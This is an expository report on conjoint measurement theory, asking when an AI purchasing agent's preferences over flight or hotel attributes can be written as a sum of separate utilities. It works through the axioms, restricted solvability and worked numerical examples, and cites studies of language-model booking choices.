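# Testing whether an AI system's preferences over several attributes split into separate utilities

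## What it means for preferences over several attributes to decompose

Preferences over options with several attributes decompose when each attribute can be scored separately so that the preferred option always has the higher total score. Conjoint measurement is the theory of when such scores exist. The economists' version dates from 1960 and was reissued as Debreu (2013), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed another in 1964. Both versions were meant for human choosers, but the theory requires only a record of which options a chooser takes over which others, and an AI system's choices provide one.

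*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) proposes a field of study for the purchases that language models make on behalf of users. It starts from the economist's utility function, which adds a random error to a systematic part that depends on the option. The systematic part can make a large difference to what users pay. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real properties in New York City. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at a mean of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's mean was $393. Anyone who delegates bookings would want to know a model's preferences beforehand, and the number of choices they must observe to learn them depends heavily on whether those preferences decompose.

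### Outcomes and preferences

An attribute is one respect in which outcomes differ, such as price. A level is one value of an attribute, such as $300. An outcome is a combination of levels, one from each attribute, so a $300 flight that lasts six hours and allows no refund is an outcome with three attributes. The theory usually considers every combination of levels, including flights that no airline offers.

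The basic relation between outcomes is "at least as good as", written ≽. Strict preference and indifference follow from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

In this report, an AI system prefers flight x to flight y if it picks x when offered the two, regularly enough for an observer to rely on it. This does not imply that the system wants or feels anything. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, much as electrons are real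 phenomena behind what physicists observe. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because whether a set of choices fits a sum of separate utilities has the same answer on either view.

Hotel bookings show the limits of the behavioural sense of preference. Some of the models that Kireyev examined favoured particular hotel chains even after he allowed for price, quality and neighbourhood. That might be a preference for the brand or an association absorbed in training. Either would lead the model to book the same chain, and he concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle which it is. Five other models picked the first hotel in the list between 88% and 100% of the time. Their choices were very regular, but they followed list position, so there is no preference among hotels to describe.

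### The additive representation

An additive representation gives each attribute i a function v_i, its component utility, such that for all outcomes x and y

x ≽ y exactly when v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₙ(yₙ),

where x_i is the level of attribute i in outcome x. The sums have to get every pair right, ties included.

Take an AI purchasing agent that chooses flights by price, duration and refundability, and suppose that its choices fit

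U = −price/50 − hours, plus 1.6 if the ticket is refundable,

with price in dollars. Here are three flights and their scores.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Refundable | Price term | Duration term | Refund term | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 6 h | no | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0 | −12.0 |
| B | $400 | 3.5 h | no | −8.0 | −3.5 | 0 | −11.5 |
| C | $340 | 6 h | yes | −6.8 | −6.0 | +1.6 | −11.2 |

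The agent chooses C over B and B over A. Compared with A, flight B loses 2 units on price and gains 2.5 on time. Flight C costs $40 more than A but includes a refund right worth $80 to this agent (1.6 units at $50 each). If C cost $380, the agent would be indifferent between C and A. The formula describes the agent's choices, so the agent need not do any arithmetic, and a system that works in an entirely different way could still fit it.

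Additive preferences need not be linear. The flight agent is linear in price, so a dollar counts the same at $150 as at $900, but a component utility can have any shape. Kireyev found several price curves in models' bookings, any of which could be the price component of an additive agent. He fitted different curves to each model's bookings, always adding the price term to the terms for the other attributes. Among the 21 models that clearly disliked higher prices, a straight line fit better for ten and a logarithmic curve for ten, with one tie, by a standard criterion for comparing fits. With the straight line, a $20 discount has the same effect on a cheap room as on an expensive one, whereas with the logarithmic curve only the percentage discount matters. Two small models hardly responded to price below about $200, but their preference fell sharply above that. GPT-5.4 Nano favoured rooms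 in the second-cheapest tenth of the price range over those in the cheapest tenth.

In an additive representation, the value of a level of one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Starting from the same fare, an agent might pay an extra $80 for refundability on a two-hour flight and an extra $200 on a ten-hour flight. Its preferences would then have no additive representation, because they contain an interaction between refundability and flight length.

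### How much of the formula is in the choices

Some of the numbers in U reflect the agent's preferences, and others reflect choices made by whoever wrote the formula. Multiplying U by 50 gives −price − 50 × hours, plus 80 if the flight is refundable. The three flights then score −600, −575 and −560, which keeps them in the same order but measures them in dollars. Similarly, counting only the hours beyond the second in the original U adds 2 to every flight's score and changes no comparison.

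We can replace each v_i by αv_i + β_i without changing the preferences they represent, where α is a positive number common to all the attributes and each β_i is free. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction for analysts who help people decide between options on several criteria, describes the component utilities as interval scales with a common unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one warming is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. The utilities need a common unit because stretching the price scale without stretching the duration scale changes the agent's exchange rate between dollars and hours, and so describes a different agent.

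Flight B's price term of −8.0 and duration term of −3.5 do not show that price matters more than duration, because moving the zero point of either scale would reverse the comparison. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to treat the additive form as a weighted average and then ask which attribute is "more important". Comparisons of differences are meaningful. For example, the flight agent values saving one hour as much as saving $50.

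Kireyev relies on this when he compares models. His statistical model attaches a weight to each attribute, and all of a model's weights grow together when it chooses more consistently, so the raw weights reflect both what a model favours and how consistently it does so. Dividing the weight on review scores by the weight on price removes this common scale. For a $250 room, the resulting dollar value of one extra point on a ten-point review scale ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. The dollar values changed with the prompt format, but the ordering of the models he retested held up, so the ordering deserves more trust than any single value.

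The component utilities are fixed up to a choice of unit and zeros only when the attributes have levels fine enough for exact trade-offs. With a coarse set of outcomes, a wider range of utilities fits the same preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels on one attribute and two on the other, where the component utilities 3, 1, 0 and 3, 0.5 reproduce the order of all six outcomes. Replacing the middle level's utility of 1 with any other value between 0.5 and 2.5 gives the same order, so the order only loosely determines where that level falls between its neighbours.

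There is a different sort of freedom in the total. Since only the order of the totals matters, any increasing transformation of U describes the same choices. Take the exponential, and the sum turns into a product:

W = e^(−price/50) × e^(−hours), times about 4.95 if refundable.

W ranks every pair of flights as U does. On W's scale, refundability adds more to a good flight than to a bad one, which looks like an interaction, but taking logarithms removes it. So if an agent's choices fit a product, they also fit a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot add the condition that the total must express only order. If the numbers must also give expected utilities for gambles, or compare the sizes of preference differences, the sum and the product are no longer interchangeable.

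The transformation has to be applied to the total, because applying an increasing function to each component separately can change the ranking. Cubing each term in the table and adding the results gives −432 for A, about −555 for B and about −526 for C, so A, which was the worst flight, becomes the best.

### Ranking each attribute on its own is a weaker claim

Many agents prefer cheaper options to more expensive ones, and shorter options to longer ones, when other things are equal. Having preferences like these does not imply that an agent's preferences decompose.

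Even the weak claim can fail. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish has no ranking of wines apart from the dish. When the claim holds, it settles only comparisons in which one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, and there may be very few of these. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a consultant comparing five offices on commute, client access, services, size and cost, only one office is worse than another on every attribute where the two differ. No such pair exists among flights A, B and C.

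The remaining comparisons are trade-offs, and sometimes no sum of separate utilities can reproduce them. *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?* (Mallows and Vanderbei, 2015) gives a small example. Applied to flights that differ only in price and duration, the ranking is as follows, with 1 as the most preferred:

| | 3 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| $300 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
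| $400 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Each row gets worse with longer flights and each column gets worse with higher prices, so both attributes have a ranking of their own. Now suppose that component utilities p for price and d for duration existed. The agent prefers the $200, five-hour flight to the $300, three-hour one, so p(200) + d(5) > p(300) + d(3). It also prefers the $300, seven-hour flight to the $400, five-hour one, so p(300) + d(7) > p(400) + d(5). Add the two inequalities, strike out p(300) and d(5), which appear on both sides, and what remains is p(200) + d(7) > p(400) + d(3). But the table puts the $400, three-hour flight fourth and the $200, seven-hour flight sixth. No choice of numbers repairs this. (The condition that the order violates is double cancellation.)

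With three attributes, preferences can also fail to decompose because the trade-off between two attributes depends on the third. An agent might always prefer cheaper, shorter and refundable flights, yet pay up to $50 to save an hour on a non-refundable ticket and only $20 on a refundable one. No sum of separate utilities for price, duration and refundability can reproduce these preferences, even though the agent's ranking within each attribute never changes.

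Additivity requires more than a fixed ranking of the levels on each attribute, and counts by Mallows and Vanderbei show how much more. With three levels on each of two attributes and no ties, 42 orders respect both rankings, and 36 of them are additive. With four levels on each, 6,660 of 24,024 are additive, or about 28%. If one attribute has only two levels, every order that respects the rankings is additive, however many levels the other has. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) proved in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* that, outside that case, the additive share falls towards zero as the number of levels grows. These shares weight all such orders equally, and nobody thinks an AI system's preferences are drawn that way, but they indicate what a test can detect. Data on a two-level attribute and one other cannot distinguish an additive agent from one that merely ranks the levels of each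 attribute, whereas with four levels on each, additivity can fail in many ways.

### What additivity is worth to someone predicting an agent

Suppose an agent chooses among outcomes with five attributes of four levels each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs. An observer who assumes only that the agent has some consistent strict ranking needs nearly 8,800 two-way comparisons to be sure of identifying it.

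If the agent is additive, it has 20 component values, four for each attribute. Setting the worst level of each attribute to zero leaves 15 numbers to estimate, and fixing the unit leaves 14. A sixth attribute with four levels would quadruple the outcomes to 4,096 but add only three numbers. The observer can estimate these values from a modest set of choices and then predict the agent's behaviour on combinations it has never faced. These predictions can be wrong because they rely on additivity, and a formula can fit the observed choices well even if the agent treats some untested combination quite differently.

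Apparent evidence against an additive pattern can also mislead. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 consumer-choice trials and found that price affected choices far more when the competing products had equal ratings. They interpret this as a hierarchical rule in which the models fall back on price when the dominant cue doesn't distinguish the products. But an additive agent would show the same pattern, because equal ratings can't outweigh a difference in price. Even a strict rule that compares ratings first and uses price only to break ties can be written as a sum when each attribute has finitely many levels, by making the smallest step in ratings worth more than the entire range of prices.

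## The axioms behind an additive utility, and the part restricted solvability plays

An observer can see an agent's choices but not its component utilities, so the theorem of additive conjoint measurement states conditions on the preferences under which component utilities must exist. The version in common use comes from the 1971 treatise *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, which followed earlier versions by Debreu and by Luce and Tukey. Bouyssou and Pirlot state it in two parts, both of which assume restricted solvability on every attribute.

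- With two attributes that both matter, an additive representation exists if and only if the preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition.
- With three or more attributes that matter, an additive representation exists if and only if the preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence and the Archimedean condition.

Every additive agent satisfies the conditions inside the "if and only if", but an additive agent can fail restricted solvability, which stands outside it. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, give an example. Let the levels of the first attribute be all real numbers and those of the second only rational numbers, and rank outcomes by the sum of the two, which makes the preferences additive. Then (√2, 0) is worse than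 (0, 2) and better than (0, 0), so restricted solvability requires a level q that makes (0, q) exactly as good as (√2, 0). The second attribute has no such level, because q would have to be √2, which is not rational.

### The conditions that every additive agent meets

A weak order is complete and transitive:

x ≽ y or y ≽ x, for all x and y;
if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

An additive utility ranks options by their total utilities, which are numbers, so the preferences it represents must be complete and transitive. Transitivity must hold for indifference too, which is more demanding than it looks. An agent violates it if it treats any two fares a dollar apart as equally good but prefers a fare of $300 to one of $400.

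For independence, write (a, s) for an outcome with level s on attribute i and levels a on all the others. Then

(a, s) ≽ (b, s) exactly when (a, t) ≽ (b, t),

for every attribute i, all levels s and t of it, and all a and b. In a sum of utilities, v_i(s) appears on both sides of the first comparison and v_i(t) on both sides of the second, so neither can affect the result. Applying the condition repeatedly lets us change several shared levels, one after another.

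Weak independence restricts the independence condition to pairs of outcomes that differ on a single attribute. It means that the ranking of each attribute's levels doesn't depend on the other attributes. The agent that pays $50 to save an hour on a non-refundable ticket and $20 on a refundable one satisfies weak independence but violates independence. With only two attributes, the conditions are the same, because two outcomes that share a level on one attribute can differ only on the other.

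The Thomsen condition concerns two attributes. For all levels x₁, y₁, z₁ of the first and x₂, y₂, z₂ of the second,

if (x₁, x₂) ∼ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ∼ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ∼ (z₁, y₂),

where ∼ means indifference. The cancelling argument applied earlier to the ranking of nine flights shows that every additive agent meets it: here the utilities of y₁ and x₂ cancel. Double cancellation is the same condition with ≽ in place of ∼ throughout. It implies the Thomsen condition, because an indifference is a weak preference in both directions. The converse fails on a small set of outcomes. The ranking of nine flights violates double cancellation, but it contains no ties, so the Thomsen condition has nothing to apply to. Under the assumptions of the theorem the two are interchangeable.

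An attribute is "essential" if changing its level alone sometimes makes an outcome strictly better. The axioms required for an additive utility depend on the number of essential attributes, even if the listing shows more. For a booking agent that ignores refundability, only price and duration are essential, so its preferences must satisfy the Thomsen condition.

The Archimedean condition excludes differences in value that are infinitely large compared with others. Its exact statement uses standard sequences, which come below.

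### Restricted and unrestricted solvability

Restricted solvability on attribute i is the following condition, with z standing for fixed levels of the other attributes:

if (a, z) ≽ x ≽ (b, z), then x ∼ (c, z) for some level c of attribute i.

Suppose the target x is a nine-hour flight that costs $250, and an eight-hour flight is better than the target at $250 but worse at $500. Restricted solvability then requires that some fare make the eight-hour flight exactly as good as the target. It requires this only when some eight-hour flights are better than the target and others are worse, so there may be no match if even the most expensive eight-hour flight is better.

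Unrestricted solvability drops the bracketing condition and requires a match for every target and every z. Few real agents could satisfy it. For the agent with U = −price/50 − hours, a target of a three-hour flight at $50 scores −4. A 30-hour flight reaches −4 only at a price of −$1,300, so the airline would have to pay the passenger. Bouyssou and Pirlot make the same point with a firm that compares an investment in software with one in the cocaine trade. Unrestricted solvability, unlike restricted solvability, would require some profit large enough to make up for the damage to the firm's reputation.

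The stronger solvability condition makes the proofs much simpler. But Luce and Louis Narens wrote in 1983 that they had once regarded weakening solvability as largely a technical matter, and that they now knew this to be false. Ghosh and colleagues use the passage as an epigraph.

### Building the utilities with a standard sequence

One can measure the length of a rod by laying copies of a shorter rod end to end and counting them. The copies form a standard sequence, which Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, compare to the centimetre marks on a ruler. Fares can't be laid end to end in this way, so conjoint measurement uses a fixed interval on one attribute as the unit for measuring another.

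Suppose flights differ only in price and duration, and the agent is the one with U = −price/50 − hours. The observer doesn't know this formula and can only ask which flights the agent finds equally good. The unknown component utilities are p for price and d for duration. The observer sets p($250) = 0 and d(8 h) = 0, and uses the loss from flying nine hours instead of eight as the unit, so d(9 h) = −1. Each row of the table then describes one search for two flights that the agent finds equally good.

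| Flight to match | Held fixed | Better than the target | Worse than the target | Level that restricted solvability supplies | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250, 9 h | 8 h | $250 | $500 | $300 | p = −1 |
| $300, 9 h | 8 h | $300 | $500 | $350 | p = −2 |
| $350, 9 h | 8 h | $350 | $500 | $400 | p = −3 |
| $300, 9 h | $250 | 9 h | 14 h | 10 h | d = −2 |
| $300, 10 h | $250 | 10 h | 14 h | 11 h | d = −3 |

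The first row gives ($250, 9 h) ∼ ($300, 8 h), so in any additive representation

p(250) + d(9) = p(300) + d(8), and hence p(250) − p(300) = d(8) − d(9) = 1.

The second row gives ($300, 9 h) ∼ ($350, 8 h), and by the same steps p(300) − p(350) = 1. So $250, $300 and $350 are equally spaced in value. The observer infers this from the two indifferences alone, without using the equal gaps in dollars. An agent with a logarithmic price curve could also give $300 in the first row, but its sequence would continue with $360 and $432, because each step would have to raise the fare by the same percentage.

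The last two rows reverse the method, using the step from $250 to $300 to measure durations. In all five rows, the construction stops unless the level in the fifth column exists. The bracketing levels matter too, because if the most expensive available fare were $320, nothing in the second row would be worse than the target, and the price sequence would end at $300. The observer could then start again with a smaller unit, such as the difference between 8 and 8½ hours.

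Measuring the levels between these steps requires smaller units. A fare of $310 falls between $300 and $350, so p(310) lies between −1 and −2. A half-hour unit gives fares $25 apart and puts p(310) between −1 and −1.5. As the units shrink, the bounds converge to −1.2. Once the observer has chosen the zeros and the unit, the procedure determines every other value, so the component utilities have no other freedom.

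In general, a standard sequence on an attribute is a series of levels a¹, a², a³, … for which (aᵏ, r) ∼ (aᵏ⁺¹, s) at every step k, where r and s are fixed levels of the other attributes and are not equally good. For the fares, r is nine hours and s is eight. The Archimedean condition can now be stated exactly:

if some level of the attribute is better than every member of a standard sequence, and some level is worse than every member, then the sequence is finite.

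Additive agents must satisfy this. Each step changes the utility by the same amount, and only finitely many equal steps fit between two numbers.

An agent that chooses between tickets can violate the Archimedean axiom. Each ticket combines a cabin class with a voucher of any value, and the agent also considers the price. It always takes business class over economy, whatever the money, and within a class it prefers the larger value of voucher minus price. Economy tickets with vouchers of $50, $100, $150 and so on form a standard sequence, since each step offsets a $50 increase in price. The sequence never ends, yet every ticket in it is better than an economy ticket with no voucher and worse than a business-class ticket with no voucher. The utility difference between those two tickets would have to exceed every multiple of the utility of one step, and no real number does.

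No finite set of choices could reveal an infinite sequence. Luce and Suppes accordingly describe the corresponding condition for lengths as not directly testable.

Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that the method is demanding in practice. It depends on judgements of indifference, which are less firm than judgements of preference, and often on options that don't exist. Errors also carry forward. If the observer records $310 where the true match is $300, every later search starts from the wrong fare. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that decision analysts seldom use the method with people.

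### Why two attributes need the Thomsen condition

The observer now has utilities for four fares and four durations, and so a predicted total for each of sixteen flights. Some of the predicted ties follow from the searches. For example, ($350, 8 h) and ($250, 10 h) both have a total of −2, and both tie with ($300, 9 h), so by transitivity they tie with each other.

At −3 there is a gap. ($400, 8 h) ties with ($350, 9 h), and ($250, 11 h) ties with ($300, 10 h), both by construction. But no search has compared ($350, 9 h) with ($300, 10 h), and transitivity doesn't connect them. The Thomsen condition does. From

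($350, 8 h) ∼ ($250, 10 h) and ($250, 9 h) ∼ ($300, 8 h)

it follows that ($350, 9 h) ∼ ($300, 10 h). The same argument extends to the rest of the grid. Independence then puts the totals in the right order, because a shorter flight at the same fare is always better.

The instance used here is called the hexagon condition because its three fares and three durations form a hexagon of points on a graph. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026), a draft survey of these conditions, reports a 1998 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that the hexagon condition, though logically weaker than the Thomsen condition, is equivalent to it when independence and restricted solvability hold.

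Could the missing tie follow from the other conditions in some less obvious way? It can't, and a formula that *Notes on Separability of Preferences* takes from Peter Fishburn's 1970 textbook shows why. Let x be a comfort score between 1 and 3, let y be a punctuality score between 1 and 5, and let the agent rank flights by xy + xʸ. Some of the values are:

| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
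| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The value rises with each score whatever the other score is, so independence holds. It also varies smoothly, so if one score puts the value above a target and another puts it below, some score between them matches the target exactly. Restricted solvability therefore holds, and so does the Archimedean condition. The table has (2, 1) ∼ (1, 3), both worth 4, and (1, 5) ∼ (3, 1), both worth 6. The Thomsen condition then requires (2, 5) and (3, 3) to tie, but they are worth 42 and 36. The agent therefore has no additive representation, even though it satisfies every other condition of the two-attribute theorem.

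The problem can also be seen geometrically by plotting flights as points, with price on one axis and duration on the other. The lines of equal price, the lines of equal duration and the agent's indifference curves form three families of curves. Replacing price and duration with their component utilities stretches the axes. If the agent is additive, this turns the indifference curves into parallel straight lines, because the two utilities have a constant sum along each curve. Debreu based his 1960 paper on a theorem about when three families of curves can be turned into three families of parallel lines. Gerhard Thomsen had proved it earlier for differentiable curves.

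### How a third attribute replaces it

When three attributes matter, independence makes it unnecessary to assume the Thomsen condition separately. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this result strange and give the heuristic explanation that independence is much stronger than weak independence once there are three attributes. The flight example shows how this works.

Add a baggage allowance, and suppose that all the ties found so far were between flights with 20 kg. The observer looks for the allowance at which an eight-hour flight is exactly as good as a nine-hour flight with 20 kg at the same price. Suppose it is 10 kg. Restricted solvability supplies this level, provided that some smaller allowance would make the eight-hour flight worse. The missing tie now follows in three steps:

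($350, 9 h, 20 kg) ∼ ($350, 8 h, 10 kg)
∼ ($250, 10 h, 10 kg)
∼ ($300, 10 h, 20 kg).

The first step trades an hour for 10 kg, which independence allows at any shared price. The second step uses the known tie between ($350, 8 h) and ($250, 10 h), but with a shared allowance of 10 kg instead of 20 kg.

The third step follows from two ties. The option ($250, 9 h, 20 kg) ties with ($300, 8 h, 20 kg) by the first search, and with ($250, 8 h, 10 kg) because 10 kg was chosen to make them tie. So ($250, 8 h, 10 kg) ties with ($300, 8 h, 20 kg), and changing their shared duration from eight hours to ten preserves the tie.

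Each step changes a level that two flights share while they differ on both other attributes. Weak independence does not justify such a change, which cannot arise with only two attributes. The argument also requires the 10 kg allowance to exist. When the range of allowances is too narrow to offset a whole hour, a proof has to combine smaller steps.

Wakker's (1988) *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* gives an example of what can happen when the third attribute is too coarse. An agent ranks outcomes with three real-valued attributes, but responds only to whether each level is negative, zero or positive. Moving up one category adds 1 point on the first or second attribute and 5 on the third. The agent ranks outcomes by total points, except that it strictly prefers (1, 0, c) to (0, 1, c) for every level c of the third attribute, even though their totals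 are equal.

These preferences are a weak order, satisfy independence and depend on all three attributes, but they are not additive. The agent is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If the preferences were additive, each indifference would give an equation between sums of utilities. Adding the two equations and cancelling would give (1, 0, 0) ∼ (0, 1, 0), which contradicts the exception. The argument with the baggage allowance doesn't apply here, because no change in the third attribute is worth only 1 point. Restricted solvability also fails, because (0, 0, 1) scores 5, while (1, 0, c) can score 6, 1 or −4 but never 5.

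Wakker imagines a scientist who observes this agent's choices among all 27 combinations of −1, 0 and 1. The observations contain no violation of transitivity, completeness or independence. Nor can they refute restricted solvability on their own, since untested levels in between might supply the missing matches. But the four outcomes in the two ties, together with the strict preference, already refute additivity, which a careless scientist might miss. If the scientist is sure of the weak order and of independence, the same data show that restricted solvability must fail somewhere. Wakker concludes that conditions which no observation could refute one at a time may be refutable together. So when an AI system is tested on a finite list of options, passing tests of transitivity and independence does not establish additivity, even with three or more attributes, and cancellation must be tested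 separately.

### Continuity in place of solvability

Debreu's theorem assumes continuous preferences and connected attribute levels instead of solvability. Preferences are continuous if, for every outcome y, the set of outcomes at least as good as y and the set of outcomes no better than y both include their boundaries. For example, if a series of flights approaches some limit and each flight is at least as good as y, then so is the limit. An attribute's levels are connected if they form a set without gaps, such as all fares between $100 and $1,000. This is the topological approach. The algebraic approach of Luce, Tukey and *Foundations of Measurement* uses solvability and the Archimedean condition.

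The algebraic approach covers more cases. Krantz and his colleagues had shown that continuity on connected sets implies both restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition, so their theorem applies wherever Debreu's does. But Debreu had also proved that the utilities are continuous, which their theorem did not establish. Wakker proved that any additive representation is continuous if preferences are continuous, each attribute's set of levels is connected, and at least two attributes matter. He also did not need Debreu's technical assumption of separability.

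Conversely, some cases fall only under the algebraic approach. Wakker repeats two from *Foundations of Measurement*. In one, each of three attributes has the levels 1, 2 and 3, and the agent ranks outcomes by the sum. In the other, the levels are the rational numbers. Both satisfy restricted solvability, but neither set of levels is connected. The flight agent is another example if fares come only in multiples of $50 and durations only in whole hours. One fare step is worth exactly one hour, so every bracketed target has a match. The steps of discrete attributes don't usually match in value like this.

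How much weaker is restricted solvability than continuity? On a convex set (one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members), continuity always implies restricted solvability, and without further assumptions the converse is false. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two become equivalent under the following conditions:

- the preferences are complete and transitive;
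- they are order-dense, so that whenever x ≻ y there is an outcome z with x ≻ z ≻ y;
- they are weakly monotonic, so that raising levels never makes an outcome worse (fares and hours have to enter with a minus sign);
- the outcomes form a convex subset of n-dimensional space that is order-bounded, meaning bounded in the ordinary ordering of points by their coordinates.

The equivalence holds on the interior of the set, leaving out its edges.

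In the core of the proof, only the fare changes and everything else stays fixed. Monotonic preferences can then be discontinuous only by jumping. Order-density puts some outcome inside any such jump, and restricted solvability requires a fare that ties with that outcome, so there can be no jump there. Preferences are therefore continuous along every line parallel to an axis, and monotonicity extends this continuity to the whole interior.

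Two of their examples show what goes wrong without the assumptions. The first, in flight terms, is an agent that considers only the total of fare and baggage fee. It likes all totals under $400 equally, ranks a total of exactly $400 below them and likes all higher totals least. Restricted solvability holds because adjusting one charge can always bring the total to $400 when the target requires it. Continuity fails because totals of $399, $399.90, $399.99 and so on are all in the best group, but their limit, $400, isn't. The agent is monotonic but not order-dense, since no option ranks between a total of $400 and the totals below it.

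The second example ranks points by xy/(x² + y²), a textbook function from 1884, with the value 0 at the origin. The function is continuous along every line parallel to an axis, so restricted solvability holds. But the ranking violates monotonicity, and along the diagonal the function equals ½ everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 0.

To justify the restriction to the interior, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an agent that likes every point of a wedge-shaped set equally, except the corner, which it likes less. Its preferences are monotonic, continuous along the axes and discontinuous at the corner. However, they aren't order-dense, so the example shows only that preferences lacking order-density can be continuous along the axes but not fully continuous at an edge.

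Their list of equivalent conditions also includes one called "Archimedean", which is easy to confuse with the condition in the representation theorem. Theirs concerns mixtures, not standard sequences. If x ≻ y, then moving x slightly towards any third outcome leaves it better than y, and moving y slightly towards any third outcome leaves it worse than x. The standard-sequence condition follows from the other assumptions in the simplest setting, where fares and durations can take any value strictly between fixed limits and the agent's preferences are independent and meet the assumptions above. Restricted solvability then implies continuity, which implies the Archimedean condition by the result of Krantz and his co-authors. If price and duration are the only attributes that matter, only the Thomsen condition remains to be established.

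## When restricted solvability fails, and what the failure does not show

The representation theorem relies on two kinds of axiom. Weak order, independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition are necessary. Every additive agent satisfies them, so a single violation rules out additivity. Restricted solvability is structural in Ghosh and colleagues' sense, meaning that it limits the theorem to some of the cases where an additive representation exists. Christophe Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, calls solvability "a technicality used in the proofs". If an agent violates it, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not be additive.

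Some structural axioms rule out only trivial cases. For example, requiring that at least two attributes matter excludes only agents whose preferences leave nothing to decompose. But restricted solvability, which is also a structural axiom, excludes ordinary agents, including the flight agent from the first section.

### An additive agent that violates restricted solvability

That agent has U = −price/50 − hours, plus 1.6 if the ticket is refundable. Here are three eight-hour flights and their scores.

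| Flight | U |
|---|---|
| $300, 8 h, refundable | −12.4 |
| $260, 8 h, non-refundable | −13.2 |
| $300, 8 h, non-refundable | −14.0 |

The $300 flight ranks above the $260 flight if the $300 ticket is refundable, and below it if not. Restricted solvability then requires a level of refundability that makes the two flights exactly equal. That level would have to contribute 0.8 to U, but a ticket is either refundable or not. The condition therefore fails, even though U is a sum by construction.

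Every non-refundable eight-hour flight that costs more than $220 and less than $300 gives the same result as the $260 flight. If an airline introduced a partial refund worth $40 to this agent, the $260 flight would have a match, but targets on either side of it would still have none.

Removing levels from an attribute can easily make solvability fail, because a removed level may have been the only match for some target. Any additive representation still holds, because the remaining levels keep their utilities. So a failure of solvability may reflect only which options the airline sells.

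Nor does satisfying restricted solvability show that an agent's preferences are additive. Gonzales (1996), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, uses the formula x + y + min{x, y}, which could describe an agent that scores flights on comfort and punctuality and adds the lower score again as a bonus for balance. If both scores can be any real number, the total rises and falls continuously and without limit as either score changes, so the agent satisfies even unrestricted solvability. It also satisfies independence, since raising either score always helps. But (0.2, 0.2) ties with (0.5, 0.05) at 0.6, and (0.7, 0.05) ties with (0.2, 0.4) at 0.8. The Thomsen condition then requires (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4) to tie, but they score 1.1 and 1.3, so the preferences are not additive. The agent that ranked flights by xy + xʸ also satisfied solvability without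 having additive preferences.

### Jumps at a threshold

Solvability can also fail for an attribute with continuous levels if its value jumps. Suppose a company discourages fares above $500, and the agent deducts 3 points from any flight above that cap. Ignoring refundability, a ten-hour flight at $500 scores −20. An eight-hour flight is better than this at $500, where it scores −18, and worse at $600, where it scores −23. But no fare makes the eight-hour flight exactly as good as the ten-hour one, because it scores at least −18 up to the cap and less than −21 above it. The agent's preferences are still additive, because the deduction depends only on price and so is part of the price component.

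Now suppose the cap is $500 for flights of up to six hours and $800 for longer ones. Solvability fails in the same way, but this agent is not additive. At $400 it prefers a six-hour flight to a seven-hour one (−14 versus −15). At $600 only the six-hour flight is above its cap, so the agent prefers the seven-hour one (−19 versus −21). This reversal violates independence. An observer who recorded only the gap in the price scale could not tell the two agents apart.

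A jump in the total score does not affect either condition. For example, adding 5 points to every flight that scores above −12 does not change the ranking, so every match still holds.

### Absolute priority

An agent has a lexicographic order, with price taking absolute priority over duration, if it always takes the cheaper flight and considers duration only when the fares are equal. Restricted solvability fails on price because the agent is never indifferent between two different flights. Compared with a nine-hour flight at $300, an eight-hour flight is better at $250 and worse at $350, but no price in between makes the two equally good. The eight-hour flight is still strictly better at $300, and it becomes strictly worse at one cent more.

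If fares can take any value, these preferences have no additive representation. Suppose they had one, and let δ be the utility gained by flying eight hours instead of nine. The agent prefers any nine-hour flight to an eight-hour flight with a higher fare, however small the difference, so the utilities of any two fares must differ by more than δ. There are infinitely many fares between $200 and $300, so the utilities of a $200 fare and a $300 fare would have to differ by more than every multiple of δ, which is impossible for real numbers.

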